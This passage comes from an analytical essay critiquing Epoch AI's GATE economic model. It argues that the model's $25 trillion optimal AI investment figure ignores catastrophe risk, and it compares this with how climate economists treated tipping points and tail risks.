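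If the planner would also learn during the months of waiting whether the 5% is closer to zero or to 10%, arriving early is worse than the table suggests, because the planner loses the chance to change course. But this holds only if the evidence appears before the dangerous system does, and if adopting AI more slowly doesn't also slow the learning.

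## Can the risks be stated separately from the model?

GATE's planner has to consider the risk of catastrophe because it calculates the best amount to spend, and that amount depends on the risk. Epoch AI could answer all the calculations above by saying that GATE describes how AI affects the economy, and that people who worry about catastrophe can add their own estimate of the danger. Researchers often divide work this way. For example, an engineer can calculate a car's top speed without considering crashes, but would have to consider them to calculate the best speed to drive at.

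### The case for leaving catastrophe out

Ege Erdil made part of the case for stating the risks separately in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *How Close Are We to AGI?*, a week after GATE's launch. He warned against overselling the model and said that many economic models are "not really meant to be predictive". They show what happens in a simulated world that contains some mechanisms and lacks others. He sees GATE's main benefit as exposing beliefs that don't fit together. People may hold moderate-sounding views about software progress, chip production and investment without noticing that the combination implies very early automation. Adding a hazard rate for catastrophe would not help reveal that kind of inconsistency.

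In GATE's documentation, Epoch AI similarly recommends the model for studying the broad dynamics of automation and calls its numbers "substantially more uncertain and unreliable".

There is also no agreed hazard rate to put in. The ten-year estimates mentioned earlier run from 1% to 25%, and the AI Futures Project's example is far higher. Epoch AI's choice of rate would have largely determined the optimum, so readers who rejected the rate would have had to reject the optimum too. Potlogea and Ho had a similar worry that the more bottlenecks they added to limit the model's growth, the more they might be forcing it towards a result they wanted. That would be even easier to do with a hazard rate, because there is so little data to contradict it.

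A model can be instructive even if it describes a world that will never exist. In an online discussion of GATE in March 2025, one person asked why anybody would publish a report that assumes away existential risk, when extinction is so much worse than any other outcome. Another compared GATE to exploratory engineering, which gives engineers a sense of what is possible by designing machines that nobody can build yet.

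One widely read AI newsletter writer stated the risks separately when he used GATE. He told his readers that the model leaves out regulatory friction and the chance that people lose control of AI or die. He still found very fast growth highly plausible, as long as no such disaster happened, AI served human purposes and its capabilities kept improving.

### Adding the risk to a forecast

If the question is how fast the economy would grow, this defence works. A reader only has to multiply two probabilities:

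chance of fast growth and no catastrophe = chance of no catastrophe × chance of fast growth if there is none

Suppose a model shows output tripling by 2035 as long as there is no catastrophe. A reader who puts the chance of a catastrophe by then at 10% should give the tripling a probability of 90%, and a reader who puts it at 1% should give it 99%. Both can use the same run of the model without needing Epoch AI's opinion about the danger.

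A small complication arises if fast growth and catastrophe tend to occur in the same futures. Suppose AI is equally likely to raise growth to 30% a year or to 5%, and only the faster growth carries a risk of catastrophe, which is 20%. Among the futures without a catastrophe, 44% have the faster growth instead of 50%, and average growth is 16.1% instead of 17.5%. This hardly matters for GATE, because it produces one path for each choice of settings.

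The planner makes the risks harder to state separately, because it chooses how much to invest as if no catastrophe could happen. GATE's growth of 23% in 2027 comes from a run in which $25 trillion goes into AI in the first year. A world that feared a catastrophe might spend much less and grow more slowly, even if the catastrophe never came. So the forecast should be stated with two conditions, that no catastrophe happens and that people spend as if none could.

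Davidson's older model was easier to separate from the risk because he set the path of investment with rules he chose by hand. Erdil said in the interview that those rules led to unreasonable decisions at extreme settings, so Epoch AI replaced them with a planner. The planner also let the model answer a new kind of question. If people are unsure whether full automation is possible, Erdil asked, "How much should they invest?"

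### Adding the risk to an optimum

To answer Erdil's question in a dangerous world, a planner has to choose the spending I that maximises:

benefit of spending I − chance of catastrophe at I × loss from a catastrophe

GATE's optimum maximises only the benefit, without counting the risk of catastrophe. It also solves the full problem, which includes that risk, if the chance of catastrophe is the same at every level of spending. As in the two-date example, a fixed risk gives the planner little reason to invest less.

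That condition is hard to reconcile with GATE, whose planner spends $25 trillion mainly to get powerful AI sooner. If powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, the spending affects when that danger arrives and perhaps how large it is.

The risks are easiest to state separately from the model when the danger is equally large whenever AI arrives, since spending then only brings it forward. In the earlier example, bringing a 9% risk forward by a year nearly cancelled a gain of $50 trillion. A reader who puts this fixed risk at 1% can therefore still use GATE's optimum as a rough guide, but readers who think haste raises or lowers the risk can't. For those who think haste lowers it, the best investment may be above $25 trillion.

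These readers can't correct the published figure either. Suppose each dollar of AI spending causes 20 cents of expected harm. If survival is worth $9,600 trillion, as in the break-even calculation, then every extra $1 trillion of spending raises the chance of extinction by about 1 in 48,000. How much the figure needs correcting depends on how quickly the net gain from one more dollar shrinks as spending rises.

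| Fall in the net gain per dollar with each extra $1 trillion | Optimum without the harm | Optimum with 20 cents of harm per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $25 trillion | $5 trillion |
| 4 cents | $25 trillion | $20 trillion |
| 10 cents | $25 trillion | $23 trillion |

A modeller would report $25 trillion in all three cases, although the harm reduces the optimum by 80% in the first and by 8% in the last. If the modeller instead published total welfare at several levels of spending, such as $1 trillion, $5 trillion and $25 trillion, readers could see how much welfare each increase adds and subtract the harm they expect it to cause.

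They would still need an estimate of how much the danger would change if the world spent another trillion dollars. The survey figures quoted earlier are estimates of the total danger only.

Reading GATE qualitatively doesn't avoid the problem. Potlogea and Ho's conclusion that current investment is probably too low was already qualitative. Replacing "$25 trillion" with "much more than today" removes some false precision, but a harm the model leaves out could make "less than today" the right answer.

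### When another policy controls the danger

A modeller can also assume that somebody else will control the danger. An economist who recommends a new motorway may assume that the police will enforce the speed limit. For AI, the equivalent might be a regulator that tests every system and keeps the hazard rate close to zero.

The assumption changes the optimum unless safety costs the same no matter how much the world invests. In the two-date example, with a return of 20, a weight of 0.5 and log utility, the planner invests 30 of today's 100 units when there is no danger. The next table assumes that AI is dangerous but that safety measures remove the danger completely.

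| Cost of the safety measures | Investment in capability | Spending on safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | 30.0 | 0 | 30.0 |
| 5 units, whatever the investment | 28.3 | 5.0 | 33.3 |
| 10% of the investment in capability | 27.0 | 2.7 | 29.7 |
| 50% of the investment in capability | 18.9 | 9.4 | 28.3 |
| 100% of the investment in capability | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 |

A fixed safety cost makes little difference. But if every unit of capability needs half a unit of safety work, the planner builds 37% less capability, while total spending on the two falls by only 6%. So a figure like $25 trillion could be roughly right as a budget for AI and safety together, but much too high as a guide to how many chips to buy.

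Other controls delay automation. Suppose full automation would otherwise arrive in ten years, but governments allow it only after safety research meets a certain standard, which takes twelve years however many chips the world owns. GATE's growth forecast might then need little more than a two-year shift. But the case for spending $25 trillion immediately would mostly disappear. By the rough calculation given earlier, that spending is worthwhile only if it brings full automation forward by about half a year, and in this case it couldn't bring it forward at all.

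The early chips would have some other uses, but not enough to justify their price. Epoch AI's launch post for *GATE* described the early investment as "generating little initial economic output" and attributed that investment to the huge incentive to speed up automation. A safety policy that works by delay removes that incentive.

### Whether one line of warning is enough

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, criticises economic models of advanced AI more broadly in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly everything people can.) He objects to economists presenting a narrow analysis as a broad one, but not to narrow models whose makers put a lot of effort into marking where they apply.

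He thinks this rarely happens openly. An author can always defend a paper by saying that its mathematics follows from its assumptions. Blog summaries and tweets then spread the conclusions much further, "without the hedging". A business publication did something similar to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work when it turned a result with several conditions into advice to outrun risk.

Kulveit is most concerned about what he calls crucial considerations, each of which can reverse a result. If an analysis depends on ten of them, and the usual view of each has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6%. This illustration is too harsh in one respect, because two errors can cancel out. But one such consideration is enough to undermine GATE's investment figure.

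A commenter on the post asked for clear examples of conclusions that fail, noting that predictions of explosive growth don't seem to depend on whether AI systems become consumers or influence what people want. Kulveit gave Daron Acemoglu's forecast of small productivity gains and Philip Trammell's essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* as examples. He estimated that Acemoglu's central assumptions have roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding, and Trammell's roughly 1 in 100.

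One reader of a critique of Trammell's essay found that most of the critique's points came down to two risks, that AI systems might be misaligned and that institutions such as law, democracy and markets might break down. The reader concluded that Trammell should say he assumes neither will happen, but shouldn't have to list ten assumptions.

Kulveit disagreed, because much of the debate is about who will get the income from AI. He imagined a rich philanthropist who puts AI systems in charge of a foundation for scientific progress. The foundation keeps its intellectual property and reinvests what it earns, so none of the income goes to people. A disclaimer about alignment would not cover this case, because the AI systems do exactly what the founder asked for and so are not misaligned in the usual sense.

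The reader's single sentence would be enough for most growth forecasts, and Kulveit's longer list is more appropriate for questions about income. Neither is enough for optimal investment, because people who are warned that the planner ignored catastrophe still won't know what the planner would have chosen if it had taken catastrophe into account.

An economist who replied to Kulveit gave a practical reason why standard assumptions persist. Small changes to established models are much easier to publish, because journal editors are cautious and reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups.

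### What Epoch AI told its readers

Readers of Epoch AI's publications got many warnings about GATE's accuracy and almost none about danger.

| Publication | Advice on reading the results | Mention of harm from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical paper, March 2025 | Explore scenarios | None in the discussion of limitations |
| Launch post, 21 March 2025 | Not precise predictions | None |
| Online documentation | Conditional forecasts, most useful for broad dynamics | Environmental effects of waste heat |
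| Newsletter, 20 June 2025 | Qualitative conclusions | One clause in brackets |
| Impact report, 16 January 2026 | A framework that still needs calibration | None in the passage on GATE |

The technical paper, *GATE*, has the longest list of caveats. It discusses seven structural limitations: technology outside AI, the single measure of effective compute, training data, workers who change jobs, competition between firms, the simple list of tasks, and other bottlenecks. All seven, and the four extensions it proposes for later versions, concern how quickly AI develops or how much it adds to output.

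The GATE paper says its model is meant to assist policymakers. It suggests simulating policies, but only to see how regulation or subsidies change "the timeline and extent of automation".

The launch post has the same gap, because its caveats about other technologies and robots concern only the speed of growth. The post thanks Ben Golub for an extensive review, and in his published review Golub raises the possibility that harm to others makes slower development better. The modellers had therefore probably heard the objection by then.

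The documentation answers ten common questions, none of them about risk. One is about what happens after full automation, where catastrophe might naturally come up. Epoch AI replies that GATE probably predicts this period badly; for example, the planner stops training AI systems once they can do every human task.

Potlogea and Ho's newsletter is the exception because it includes a caveat about negative externalities, but the caveat appears in brackets at the end of the section on investment. The subtitle says that GATE "supports much larger investments", and the summary near the top repeats this without the caveat. In their conclusion, they argue that GATE deserves some trust because some critics think it predicts too much growth and others too little. That is a reasonable argument about growth, but it doesn't support the investment figure, because a model could get the growth rate exactly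 right and still leave out the harm.

By January 2026, Epoch AI had dropped the warning about harm. Epoch AI (2026) wrote in its yearly impact report that GATE illustrates how explosive growth could come with more than a fifth of output going into AI, "even under conditions of uncertainty" about how much AI can automate. This is hard to reconcile with the newsletter, where investment fell to about 15% of output once Potlogea and Ho added such uncertainty and the research wedge. Epoch AI may have had other settings in mind, but it reported only the higher figure.

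Epoch AI never hid the omission. Anyone who looks at the equations can see that they leave out catastrophe, and the newsletter author mentioned above noticed this within days. But policymakers, who are among the model's intended users, are less likely to read the equations.

There is no sign so far that any government has based a decision on GATE's investment figure. In its impact report, Epoch AI counts 107 notable mentions of its work in 2025 and names four, from the US Federal Reserve, the International Energy Agency, the *Financial Times* and the AI 2027 scenario. It links none of the four to GATE. Epoch AI also briefed members of the US Congress and British officials that year, but it doesn't say whether the model came up. The testimonials in the report praise Epoch AI's data and benchmarks. So the danger that people will take the figure as advice lies mostly in the future.

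### The modellers' later work

On 17 April 2025, four weeks after GATE's launch, three people who worked on it announced a startup that builds training environments for AI systems (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025, *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*). The startup's purpose is to enable "the full automation of the economy". They valued the market at the world's total wages, which they estimated at around $60 trillion a year. They wrote that they wanted to realise the benefits "as soon as possible" and didn't discuss risks in the announcement.

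Some people who worry about AI reacted angrily. According to Fortune, Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor, and others questioned Epoch AI's integrity.

The three founders' reasoning resembles the explanation for GATE's $25 trillion, which is that all human labour is worth so much that spending a great deal to automate it sooner is justified. This shows that they take the argument seriously, but it doesn't affect whether the equations are right. The model's other contributors did not found the company, and two of them, Potlogea and Ho, later wrote the only caveat about harm.

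Epoch AI has since hired Trammell, an economist who has included catastrophe in a growth model. He was its head of economics by June 2026, according to the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026).

### How climate economists dealt with catastrophe

Epoch AI calls GATE an integrated assessment model, a term borrowed from climate economics. Climate modellers use the term for models that include both the economy and the warming it causes, with damage from the warming reducing output. GATE combines the economy with the engineering of AI systems, but it doesn't include any damage from AI.

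Climate economists argued for years about whether their models gave enough weight to catastrophe. Nordhaus included climate damage in his model from the start, and in versions from around 2000 he explicitly allowed for catastrophic outcomes, based partly on a survey of experts. But total damage still rose smoothly with temperature and stayed modest. In the 2016 version, 3°C of warming reduces world income by about 2%, and 6°C reduces it by about 8.5%.

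Nicholas Stern argued in *The Structure of Economic Modeling of the Potential Impacts of Climate Change* (2013) that economic models of climate change grossly underestimate the risk. In most of them, warming reduces each year's output by a fraction while underlying growth continues, and large-scale loss of life hardly features. GATE has a more extreme version of the same problem.

Martin Weitzman made a more mathematical criticism in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). If the probability of outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse, and welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, the expected loss can be infinite. How much society should pay to avoid it then depends on where the modeller cuts off the worst cases, and hardly at all on ordinary estimates of damage.

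Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that this result holds only under special assumptions about probabilities and utility. He also pointed out that societies can learn as the climate changes and cut emissions before the worst happens. This second point is weaker for AI if most of the danger comes within a few months, as in Gan's scenario.

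In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), Robert Pindyck argued that we learn "very little" from the models, mainly because they offer almost nothing on catastrophe. He proposed listing some plausible catastrophic outcomes, giving each a rough probability, and estimating from these how much emissions should fall. This differs from stating the risk separately from the model, because Pindyck wanted the rough estimate to replace the model's carbon price. Epoch AI's readers would have to combine such an estimate with a figure that the planner had already optimised without any risk.

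Other economists kept the models and added tipping points, which are abrupt and lasting changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Three well-known studies reached very different results:

- Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger, in *Economics of Tipping the Climate Dominoes* (2016), added three tipping points that make each other more likely. The optimal carbon tax nearly doubled.
- Yongyang Cai, Timothy Lenton and Thomas Lontzek, in *Risk of Multiple Interacting Tipping Points Should Encourage Rapid CO2 Emission Reduction* (2016), added five. The cost of emitting a ton of carbon dioxide rose almost eightfold, from $15 to $116, partly because they also changed how the planner treats risk.
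- Simon Dietz and colleagues, in *Economic Impacts of Tipping Points in the Climate System* (2021), combined earlier research on eight. The cost rose by about 25% in their main estimate, with a 10% chance that it more than doubles.

There were no agreed probabilities for these events either, and Cai and colleagues took theirs from an existing survey of experts. A government setting a carbon price can still learn more from these studies than from a single price with a note that it excludes tipping points, because the studies show how much the price changes under each set of assumptions. Epoch AI could likewise report results for AI under several hazard rates without endorsing any of them.

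The results would probably vary even more than in climate economics, because geologists can study past collapses of ice sheets but there is no record of AI catastrophes. The direction of the correction is also less certain. In all three studies, the combined tipping points raised the carbon price, although Dietz and colleagues found that a slowdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation slightly lowered it. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner showed that faster AI development can lower the total risk under some assumptions. A version of GATE that included catastrophe might therefore put optimal investment above $25 trillion under some hazard assumptions and below current spending under others.
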